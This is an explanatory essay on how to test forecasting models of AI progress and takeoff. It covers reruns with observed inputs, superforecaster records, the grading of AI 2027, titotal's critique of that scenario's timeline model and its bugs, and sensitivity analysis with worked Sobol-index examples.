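A forecast can miss because the model is wrong or because its inputs are wrong, and climate scientists have a way to distinguish the two. A climate model calculates how much warming a given path of emissions would cause. Nobody in 1980 could have known how much coal and oil the world would burn by 2010, so it seems unfair to blame a model's physics for a bad guess about emissions.

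*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with observations. Ten were consistent with the warming that occurred. Fourteen were consistent when judged on warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. James Hansen's 1988 projection was too hot mainly because he overestimated future levels of certain gases.

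A takeoff model can be tested more directly by entering the compute and algorithmic progress that actually occurred and rerunning it. For example, the one-line formula's published date was 2046, which assumed that compute would grow tenfold every two years. Suppose compute instead grows tenfold every year, and AI able to do every task still arrives in 2046. Rerunning the formula with the faster growth gives 2035, about eleven years too early. The published date would have been right only because the error in the compute assumption cancelled the error in the formula.

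Davidson's model originally gave a date of 2040. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than he had assumed, and according to the AI Futures Project, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with the new data. So underestimating this progress added about a decade to the original forecast.

This is a weaker result than the climate one, because Hausfather and colleagues could compare their adjusted projections with measured temperatures. Nobody has yet observed the outcome that Davidson's model predicts, so the rerun gives a better-informed forecast but doesn't measure its accuracy. Inputs and results are also harder to separate in Davidson's model. A climate model takes emissions as an input, but Davidson's model calculates algorithmic progress with its own research equation. Entering the observed progress therefore corrects part of the model's output and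 skips a test that the equation might have failed.

A fairer test would supply only the model's external inputs and check everything else it computes against what happened, including intermediate values such as the share of tasks that AI can do or how much AI speeds up research. Davidson's surprise in November 2026 suggests that his own expectations, at least, had been too low for the research speedup.

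GATE does poorly on a test of this kind, because investors put far less into AI in 2025 than the model has them spending.

### What superforecasters expected

If modellers can't be trusted to choose inputs, people with a proven forecasting record could be asked instead. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and superforecasters about some of the quantities in Cotra's model. The superforecasters had done exceptionally well in earlier contests on political and economic questions.

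The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI measured trends and extended them, and in its data the cost of the largest runs had been more than doubling every year. The superforecasters' figure proved too low well before 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training it had cost more than $100 million.

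The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, worked with the researcher Rose Hadshar to put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model. With the same equations and biological anchors, the median for transformative AI came out around 2090 rather than 2050.

Cotra's inputs were also too cautious. She assumed that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would halve every two to three years. Epoch later estimated that, for language models, it halves about every eight months.

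The superforecasters did no better at predicting AI capabilities. They put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

Extending trends was the better method here, but it has also failed. GATE's trend of five powers of ten a decade implies that the largest training run roughly triples every year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that no leading company trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5 in the year after OpenAI released it in February 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo are very unsure of this estimate, because companies no longer publish the sizes of their training runs.

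### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario made dated predictions about many measurable quantities, so the team behind it could grade them before the predicted takeoff. For each quantity, the team divided the actual pace of change by the pace in the scenario. A value of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast.

In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. The components varied a lot:

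- The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion predicted.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario had the leading company reaching that in June.
- METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the authors had published, which they had drawn wrongly.

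The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions into categories gives 58% to 66%, and counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the grouped figure.

A critic quoted in Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, objected that the 65% consists mostly of things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's speed-up of software research, which drives everything in the scenario's second half, was at only 17% of the predicted level. A defender of the scenario replied that the revenue of leading companies had since overtaken the prediction. The objection is a good one, since revenue can grow quickly without AI doing any research.

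By August the AI Futures Project had raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may come from dropping older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which were among the worst misses. The project still graded itself harshly on some points. Its biggest numerical error was on public interest in AI, and there was no sign that China had merged its AI companies into one national project, as it does in the scenario in mid-2026.

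In August, AI's acceleration of research had been further behind the scenario's schedule than most of the other quantities. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as putting it five months ahead. Research inside the companies can hardly have changed that much in three months. More likely, the earlier estimates were too low, the November one is too high, or both. Forecasts of revenue and benchmark scores, which are easy to look up, were off by modest amounts. AI's acceleration of research matters most to a takeoff model, but it is hard to measure even after the fact.

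Others think the scenario is still far ahead of reality. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with OpenAI and Google data on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time in the companies' own work. AI 2027 implied tasks more than a hundred times longer. Estimates that extend METR's trend were also too long, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Some gap is to be expected because everyday company work is messier than METR's tests. But Naam also found that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either projection implied.

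On the few quantities that can be compared, AI 2027 did about as well as forecasters without a takeoff model, or better. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, a much larger error than AI 2027 made for OpenAI's revenue.

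### Do compute-based forecasts have a good record?

The AI Futures Project thinks that forecasting from compute has "a surprisingly good track record". Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg made their predictions decades ago, and their dates hold up well against what their contemporaries would probably have said. This view has some merit. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median answer was 2047 for when machines would outperform people at every task and 2116 for when every occupation would be automated. Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028 are far closer than either median to what most forecasters who use a model now expect.

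But three people is a very small sample, and their forecasts weren't independent. All three compared the brain with a computer and extended the same falling price of computation, so if one was roughly right, the others would be too. Moravec also made two forecasts. His first date, 2010, turned out to be wrong, and he had already replaced it with 2040 in 1999. Counting only the second forecast would make the method look more accurate than it is.

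The list of forecasters is probably also biased toward those who look right. People remember Kurzweil and Legg because their dates now look plausible, but anyone who used the same reasoning in the 1990s to predict human-level AI for 2005 has probably been forgotten. To judge the method, someone would have to collect every such forecast from the period, along with forecasts made in other ways, rather than rely on a comparison with what contemporaries "probably would have said".

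The predicted dates have not arrived, so saying that these forecasts hold up well means only that they agree with current forecasts, several of which derive from the same method. Kurzweil and Legg will have been remarkably accurate if AI that can do nearly everything appears by 2029, but wrong if it takes until 2045, in which case Cotra's 2050 will have been close.

If the current forecasts are about right, the record supports paying attention to compute, but not building elaborate models of it. Two simple extrapolations from around 2000 are closer to the current forecasts than Cotra's 2020 report or Davidson's 2023 simulation, although both had far more data and many more equations. A simple trend also gave a date close to the newest model's. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model put the Automated Coder in late 2030, while extending the revenue of AI companies until it matched the whole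 world economy gave the end of 2031.

Forecasting without a model has also succeeded at least once. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a story called "What 2026 Looks Like", which he says was based almost entirely on intuition. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who missed the publication date could mistake the story for a slightly garbled history of the years that followed.

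## Errors in a model's structure

Oreskes and colleagues warn that different models can fit the same data. This problem is especially serious for forecasts, because equations that fit the past equally well can diverge afterwards. Monte Carlo simulation does not protect against this. Robert Pindyck makes a similar complaint about simulations of the climate and the economy.

The timelines model for AI 2027 is a well-documented case, because Lifland and Jurkovic published the code and titotal, a computational physicist, went through it two months later. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal disputed some inputs but objected mainly to the equations and to how little evidence supported them.

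### A curve that reaches infinity

In the model's superexponential runs, each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. If T is the first doubling time and r is 0.9, the time needed for n doublings is a geometric series:

T + Tr + Tr^2 + … + Tr^(n−1) = T(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

Multiplying the left side by r turns each term into the next. Subtracting the result from the original leaves T − Tr^n, and dividing by 1 − r gives the right side. As n grows, r^n shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches T / (1 − r), or 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so a curve that starts in April 2025 reaches an infinite time horizon around the beginning of 2029. For later dates the formula gives complex numbers, which cannot be lengths of time.

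The starting horizon does not appear in this limit. From 15 minutes, the curve takes about 37 months to reach the ten-year horizon that Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, sixty billion times shorter, it takes just under 45 months. titotal reports that a Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

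The simulation stops using the curve once it reaches the required horizon, so an infinite horizon in 2029 was never part of the forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* also gives a reasonable answer to the nanosecond example, which is that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is. If AI's horizon were only 15 nanoseconds today, AI would be much further back on the same curve, where the model's own arithmetic gives a doubling time of about 16 years.

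But this makes the forecast depend heavily on the 10%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, reaching Lifland's threshold takes 51 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, and 28 months if each is 15% shorter. The original simulation varied the first doubling time from run to run, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, but used the same 10% in every superexponential run. Lifland's June 2025 update replaced the fixed 10% with a distribution.

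### Why the trend might bend upwards

The main argument given for a superexponential trend starts from an AI that reliably outdoes experts at tasks of every length. Such an AI would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of compute, growth has to become faster than exponential at some point. METR's own researchers had made the same argument.

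A second argument is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take a lot of new specialised knowledge, but someone who can manage a thousand-year project needs to learn little more to manage a two-thousand-year one. titotal doubts that this holds for AI, which learns from examples, because short tasks have far more examples and tutorials than long ones.

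The authors' third argument for a superexponential trend was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this makes such a trend less likely. If one model comes out seven months after its training and the next comes out one month after, the release dates are six months closer together than the training dates, so progress looks faster than it was. The authors withdrew the argument.

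The argument from infinite horizons is a good reason to expect the trend to bend eventually, but it can't be used to date the bend. The AI Futures Project accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Lifland also tried to estimate the curve's shape by judging how hard various jumps in horizon are, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing a jump from one to four hours with a jump from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last. Comparing weeks with years implied 30% less. The curve he chose assumes a constant percentage, which can't fit both judgments, but he kept it because he found nothing better that was equally simple.

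In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview about AI 2027, Lifland said the difficulty of setting the trend's shape was one of the two biggest limitations of forecasting from time horizons. Even so, he had by then raised the probability of a superexponential trend from 45% to 90%.

### Curves that agree about the past

When METR's data covered only eleven AI systems, titotal fitted two curves to it, each with three adjustable numbers. The first was the AI 2027 curve. Its best fit starts at a time horizon of 9.5 minutes, which takes 4.6 months to double. Each later doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite after 55 months. In the second curve, which titotal calls "quadexp", the growth rate rises steadily. The two curves fit the data almost equally well, and both fit it better than the curves the forecast had actually used. By 2030 the AI 2027 curve gives an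 infinite time horizon, while quadexp gives one of a few months.

New data would distinguish the two curves only slowly. With titotal's fitted values, they differ by a factor of less than 1.5 after one year and about 3.4 after two. METR's estimates for individual systems have wide error bars, so a forecaster could easily wait a year and still not know which curve to believe.

titotal then drew six curves that somebody could defend by giving a plausible reason to ignore some of the data. The table shows when each reaches the horizon that Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need, 1.5 months, and when it reaches Lifland's.

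| Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| The growth rate rises steadily | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| The average growth since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
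| Growth soon levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them. No superhuman coder had appeared by early December 2026, which counts against the first two rows, unless AI passed both horizons and still could not do the job. The remaining rows will be hard to tell apart using METR's tests. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP and worked at METR at the time, said that the best systems were close to outgrowing them.

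The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have fitted well on its own blog. It agrees that the data provides little evidence about whether the trend is superexponential, and it relies on conceptual arguments instead. It disagrees with titotal about what to do when data is scarce. By titotal's count, the first method has nine parameters and the second has about five more, which is too many for eleven data points. The project replies that it would have to adjust by intuition for any factor it left out, and that including the factor in the model is more transparent. This is a good reason to write the extra parameters down, but it does not make them easier to test, and a reader who sees fourteen parameters may assume there is more evidence than there is.

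### Running the model backwards

Past data can still reveal errors in a model if someone uses it to test more than the curve fitted to it. titotal ran the simulation backwards from 2025, which its developers had not done. The simulation tracks how much AI speeds up research as well as the time horizon. With Jurkovic's inputs, AI research in 2022 would have been about 0.6 times as fast as with no AI at all. titotal calculated that progress in 2025 would then have been 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic estimated in the same write-up that AI assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

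The cause was a bug. In Lifland's inputs, AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. To fill in the values between, the code took geometric averages of the full multipliers, which makes the halfway value √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which makes it 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The error greatly overstated how much AI would speed up research in the years before the superhuman coder. It also took the multiplier below 1 when the model was extended backwards in time, which the intended formula can never do. Fixing the bug moved the median date nine months later.

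The bug also made the exponential runs fit the oldest data better. Those runs assumed a faster doubling time than the average since 2019, so they should have matched the oldest systems poorly. But the bug slowed down past research as well, and the two errors partly cancelled out. Anyone who judged the exponential runs by that fit would have preferred the version with the bug. After the correction, the exponential runs fit the oldest data worse and the superexponential runs fit better. The authors say the better fit is largely luck, because they never checked it before publishing.

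### Results that did not come from the model

The simulation did not use some of the published evidence. The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", begins with the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench. The S-shaped curve in the write-up put that date between early 2026 and early 2027 with 80% probability. titotal found that the code never used this curve and that each forecaster had typed in a range of dates instead. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

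titotal at first accused the authors of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then apologised on finding them in a table. The authors say that the curve informed their judgement, and that readers could tell the ranges did not come straight from it because the two forecasters gave different ones. They have since made the text clearer. They agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose, blamed a shortage of time, and left it out of the next model.

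The curve depended on a guess about the highest possible score. The forecasters assumed a maximum of about 2.0, compared with 1.5 for the best people. They tried values from 1.75 to 2.25, found that the date moved by about half a year either way, and wrote that the maximum made little difference. But every value they tried was above 1.5, and with a maximum of 1.4, AI would never match the best people. When titotal fitted the maximum to the data, the result implied that AI was already close to its limit. Lifland reasonably rejected that fit because METR's reference solutions score about twice as high as the implied limit. Until scores begin to level off, only knowledge from outside the data, such as those reference solutions, can settle the maximum.

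The best-known graph from AI 2027 did not come from the model either, because the authors drew it separately as a rough illustration. It showed the time horizon rising to years by March 2027. Its caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Months later the authors found that the graph's code also mistakenly shortened each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon, rather than of the horizon itself. Lifland compared the curve with simulated runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario, and found that the curve was at the edge of those runs.

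Before that, Scott Alexander, who wrote the scenario's final text, and Daniel Kokotajlo had plotted new AI systems on the graph and reported that the results supported AI 2027's prediction, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call". These comparisons did not test the model, because the drawn curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical run. The authors apologised for the graph but argued that it had understated their case, since the same results would have looked even more impressive next to the model's typical run. They are right that this would have been stronger evidence for fast progress, but it would not have been stronger evidence for the model, because results well above its typical run suggest that it is too slow.

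### What the corrections changed

When the critique came out, Lifland replied that it would not significantly move the team's overall median, but he later edited the reply to say that it might. By December 2025 the authors had corrected the errors that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and had made a few small improvements. They paid each critic $500. With Lifland's inputs, the first method's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

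The 55% was nearly twice the 30% that the same method gave after the repairs. The authors' main conclusion, that 2027 was a plausible year, needed much less precision and still held at 30%. They also argue that intuition combined with a model is a better basis for decisions than intuition alone. titotal thinks a model needs either a strong conceptual basis or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it, and recommends plans that work however AI develops.

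The model that followed, the AI Futures Model, starts its simulations in 2012, so users can compare each run with more than a decade of actual progress. This comparison makes an error like the backwards speed-up much easier to notice, but it can't show which of two curves is right if both fit the whole period.

### Weather-like and climate-like tasks

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) describes a general version of this problem. "Model-land" is an imaginary world in which the simulation is perfect and the share of runs with some result is the real probability of that result. The paper distinguishes two kinds of task by how easily forecasters can find out that their model is imperfect. In a "weather-like" task, such as predicting tomorrow's weather, forecasters can compare predictions with outcomes every day and learn how far ahead and in what conditions their model is reliable.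 In a "climate-like" task, such as predicting the temperature in 2100, the outcome comes too late to help with the decision, so forecasters have to rely on expert judgement and on how well the model reproduces the past.

Thompson and Smith point out that testing whether a model reproduces the past can give strong evidence that it is inadequate but only weak evidence that it is adequate. For example, running the AI 2027 model backwards produced a single impossible number, which was enough to expose a mistake, whereas a good fit to METR's data supported two incompatible curves equally.

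Takeoff models are used for both kinds of forecast. Forecasting next quarter's time horizon or revenue is like forecasting the weather, except that forecasters get a few results a year instead of one a day. The arrival of a superhuman coder happens only once. If a model's quarterly forecasts were accurate, that would be good evidence that it will be accurate for the next few quarters. It would be weaker evidence that the model will be accurate when AI does most of the research, because the processes that its equations describe for that stage have barely begun to have measurable effects.

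Thompson and Smith also warn about what they call the hawkmoth effect. In the related butterfly effect, a tiny error in the starting conditions of a chaotic system grows until the forecast is useless. In the hawkmoth effect, the starting conditions are exactly right but the equations are slightly wrong, and in a chaotic system this too can make the forecast wildly wrong, including its probabilities. Weather forecasters deal with the butterfly effect by running the model from many slightly different starting points. Running many different models is a much poorer remedy for the hawkmoth effect. Starting points vary in a limited number of ways, but the possible equations are unlimited, so nobody can say what a fair sample of them would look like.

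The effect, as stated, belongs to chaotic systems, so it does not prove that every slightly wrong model is useless. The growth curves in takeoff models are not chaotic, though an error in their equations can still make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose the true trend is exponential, with a doubling every 4.5 months, but a modeller wrongly makes each doubling 1% shorter than the last. The model then reaches a ten-year horizon after 68 months instead of 73, a minor error. But its curve also reaches infinity after 37.5 years, which the true one never does, so the same mistake ruins a forecast of the distant future. If each doubling is instead 10% shorter than the last, the model reaches the ten-year horizon in 37 months, about half the correct time.

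The warning about combining models applies outside chaotic systems too. In the original AI 2027 model, Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth slower than exponential. He weighted the first two equally because he favoured the superexponential curve but knew that others disagreed. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project combined three ways of setting the requirement for an Automated Coder, again with weights that each forecaster chose. Mixing several equations is better than using one, because any of them could be wrong. But the resulting percentages still partly reflect what the forecasters believed beforehand, and the mixture gives no weight to an equation that nobody thought of.

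Thompson and Smith take an example of how to handle such errors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Climate models produced a range for the global temperature in 2100 that contained 90% of the simulated outcomes. IPCC experts, many of whom had worked on those models, judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside that range, which raised the chance of an outcome outside it from one in ten to about one in three. Reporting the 90% unchanged is also a judgement, because it assumes that the models' equations are perfect.

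The measurements that forecasters put into takeoff models can have the same weakness. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes METR's November 2026 estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR combined the results of many tests into one score and found that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, and it falls outside the confidence interval.

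### Allowing for unknown errors

To allow for possible errors in his model, Lifland moved his December 2025 median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. He also moved the date by which he was 90% sure of an Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085. He explained that he would have made larger adjustments if the new model had not been better tested than the old one.

The IPCC reduced its confidence in a range without having to say whether the models projected too much or too little warming. Lifland's adjustment requires more knowledge, because moving a median later means predicting the direction of the unknown errors. He had some grounds for that prediction, since unforeseen obstacles usually delay things, and the AI Futures Project said in December 2025 that the combined effect of the factors missing from its models had so far been to push dates later.

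Events in the first year supported him. His first adjustment, in April 2025, put the superhuman coder later than the model did. Corrections to the simpler method then pushed its median back by more than two years, the direction he had guessed. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rate Lifland and Kokotajlo measured in February 2026, the scenario's takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027.

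Lifland's second adjustment has done worse. By April 2026 he had moved his median for the Automated Coder to mid-2030, slightly earlier than the model's unadjusted date. The AI Futures Project explained that AI had improved at coding faster than expected, and Lifland had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. In August he again put his forecast later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes. In November Lifland and colleagues all came to expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. That milestone is more advanced than the Automated Coder, which he had given only a 10% chance of arriving before mid-2027.

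This does not prove that the second adjustment was wrong, because the Automated Coder has not arrived and the adjustment can only be compared with newer forecasts. The April revision also came from new data about an input, so the equations could still contain errors that make the model's dates too early. But the November surprise was a failure of the whole model, which was too slow. Two adjustments, one that looks right and one that looks wrong, are a poor basis for assuming that unknown errors usually make a model's dates too early.

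In August, Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, adjusted his estimate of the length of takeoff for omissions that could make it shorter or longer. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip research and production, which could shorten a slow takeoff, so he capped the length at two, five or ten years in three quarters of his runs. It may also leave out research steps that have to happen one after another, so he set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs. These limits are guesses, but each is tied to a particular omission, so someone who disagrees can say which one is wrong.

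## Finding which assumptions drive the result

A takeoff model can have dozens of inputs, more than anyone has time to investigate. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's result changes when its inputs or equations change, so that modellers can concentrate on the ones that affect it most. Monte Carlo runs alone show how uncertain a predicted date is, but not how much of that uncertainty comes from, say, compute growth rather than the difficulty of research.

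### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method starts with every input at its best estimate. The modeller sets one input to a low value and then a high one, records both results, and resets that input before changing the next. The method is easy to understand because any change in the result must come from the input that was changed.

Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports a test of this kind on the Direct Approach, a 2023 Epoch model that estimates when AI will write scientific text that people cannot distinguish from a human scientist's. One input is how many times as much text a human judge needs as an ideal judge to spot the machine. With Epoch's range of 6.6 to 433, the median date for transformative AI was 2033. The median moved to 2039 with a range of 5 to 100, and to 2076 with a range of 2 to 5. Requiring the AI to fool the judge for ten times as much text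 moved it to 2057. Convergence Analysis found none of these values wildly implausible.

Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, objects that varying one input at a time misses what happens when several change together. In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), he gives the example of a chemical reaction that explodes only under a particular combination of conditions. A chemist who varies one condition at a time will never see the explosion.

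Saltelli and Annoni introduced a geometric version of the objection in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If a model has three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube, with the best estimates at the centre. Moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point tried lies within the largest ball that fits inside the cube, which takes up about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball takes up only 0.25% of the space. With the 33 inputs of the AI Futures Model, it takes up less than one part in a million billion.

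These percentages overstate the problem for models that simply add up a separate effect for each input. Moving one input at a time is enough for those models, because the results predict what happens in the corners. But few models are that simple. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers and could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than a tenth of them. About a third of the papers changed one input at a time, and 41% varied inputs together. Saltelli's earlier estimate that 96% of analyses were faulty came from a keyword search, which probably missed many papers that used simple versions of the better methods.

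### Dividing up the variance

The usual alternative is to vary all the inputs at once and work out how much of the spread in the results each one accounts for. The one-line formula from earlier, W = (R − C) / k, is simple enough to do this by hand. Let D be the number of powers of ten of compute still to go, R − C, and let m be the number of years developers need to gain each one, 1/k. The wait is then D times m. Suppose that D is equally likely to be 7 or 15, which is close to the ends of Epoch's range, and that m is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The four possible waits, in years, are:

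| | m = 1 | m = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 7 | 7 | 21 | 14 |
| D = 15 | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Average | 11 | 33 | 22 |

The variance of the wait is the average squared distance from the mean of 22, which is (15² + 1² + 7² + 23²) / 4 = 201. The first-order index of an input, often called its Sobol index after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the share of this variance that the input explains by itself:

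S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Y is the result, and E[Y | X_i] is its average over all the runs in which input X_i has a given value. For D, these averages are 14 and 30. Their variance is 64, so the index is 64/201, or 0.32. For m, the averages are 11 and 33, which gives an index of 121/201, or 0.60.

The two indices add up to only 0.92. The other 0.08 comes from interaction, because slow progress costs more years when there is further to go. The total-effect index includes an input's interactions:

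T_i = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y)

Here X_~i stands for every input except X_i. The total effect of D depends on how much the wait still varies when m is fixed. That variance is 16 when m is 1 and 144 when m is 3, for an average of 80. Dividing by the total variance of 201 gives an index of 0.40. The same steps give 0.68 for m. According to *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025), the difference between an input's two indices measures its interactions. Here it is 0.08 for both inputs.

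The first-order index is also the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if somebody learned the input's true value. Learning m would reduce the variance from 201 to an average of 80, a drop of 60%. If an input's total effect is near zero, the modeller can fix that input at any reasonable value.

A first-order index near zero does not show that an input is unimportant. Suppose two inputs are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the result is their product. Knowing one of them leaves the average result at zero, so both first-order indices are zero. But the two inputs together fully determine the result, and both total effects are 1. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, show the same with a standard test function in which one input has no effect by itself but matters through its interaction with another.

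The main drawback is the number of runs. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) explains that estimating both indices for p inputs takes N(p + 2) runs, where N is a sample size the analyst chooses. If N is 1,000, the AI Futures Model's 33 inputs require 35,000 runs. Separating every possible interaction among them would require estimating more than eight billion terms.

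### The threshold at r = 1

In takeoff models, the interaction between the two exponents in the research equation can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. The exponents are λ, which measures how much extra research input helps, and φ, which measures how much harder each advance makes the next.

If AI does all the research and its research effort is proportional to software efficiency S, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−φ). Each time S doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−φ), so the next doubling takes 2^(φ−λ) times as long as the last. Doublings therefore get shorter exactly when the returns to research, r = λ/φ, are above 1. The table compares two cases that differ only in λ, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

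| | λ = 0.6, φ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Time for twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | 11.2 years | 41.8 years |
| Time to grow without limit | 14.9 years | Never |

No real software can improve without limit, so the last row is a property of the equation and not a prediction. The rows above it show that λ matters more over longer periods. Changing λ alters the time for the first ten doublings by less than a factor of two, but the time for the first twenty by almost a factor of four.

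Changing one input at a time can miss this threshold. If λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.4, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. Lowering λ to 0.42 raises that factor to 0.99, and so does raising φ to 0.48. Both results are below 1, so a modeller who tests each input separately concludes that progress accelerates even if one of them is wrong. But making both changes together raises the factor to 1.04, which means progress slows down.

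r determines only whether the doublings get shorter or longer. How quickly they do so depends on the difference between λ and φ. With Epoch's defaults for software, r is 1.25 but the difference is only 0.028, so each doubling would be just 2% shorter than the last. GATE also has an assumed ceiling at 10,000 times the 2025 level of efficiency, which is about 13 doublings away. By Epoch AI's formula, the growth rate falls in proportion to the number of doublings left, so the first doubling alone reduces it by about 7.5%. That more than cancels the 2%. With these defaults, software that improved itself on a fixed stock of chips would slow down from the start even though r is above 1. GATE's explosive growth therefore has to come from chips and investment as well.

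The AI Futures Model has a more complicated condition, but its uncertainty also spans a threshold. If only research taste improves once AI does all the research, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes 20% longer than the last with median inputs, but the doublings get shorter in 38% of runs. In 17% of runs, they shrink at least as fast as in the takeoff model for AI 2027, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. A single run with median inputs would not show that either outcome is possible.

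### What the published tests found

None of the results described here for the main takeoff models includes a full set of variance-based indices. The published evidence is a mixture of changes to single assumptions, simple plots and the developers' experience with the models.

Epoch AI ran Davidson's model with 10,000 random draws but described its own ranking of the inputs as "superficial". Davidson's report is more informative because it builds up the estimate of takeoff in steps, starting with a simple calculation that leaves out automation. In that calculation, takeoff lasts about eight years if full automation requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and two to three years if it requires 100 times as much. Davidson considered anything from 10 to 100 million times as much plausible.

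A more careful simulation of human investment lengthened takeoff to 12 years. Letting AI automate research and the economy cut it to five, so this feedback loop shortens takeoff by about seven years, or a factor of 2.5. By contrast, the compute available for running AI systems hardly ever limited automation.

The training requirement mainly affects the date. Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043 across many random runs, slightly later than the 2040 that the AI Futures Project's history gives for the model. Epoch's website has an "aggressive" version that changes only the distribution for the training requirement. According to a comment under *a compute based framework for thinking about the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lowering the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 operations moves the median date to late 2033. A hundred-thousandfold cut thus brings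 full automation forward from 2043 by a little over nine years.

The evidence for GATE is weaker because it rests on Epoch's experience with the model. Epoch planned to publish a proper sensitivity analysis later. It says four inputs matter most. Two of them, the compute needed for full automation and the point where automation starts to climb, determine how many tasks AI can do at each level of compute. The other two are the returns to hardware research and to software research. Capping automation a little short of 100% usually makes little difference to the path up to the cap.

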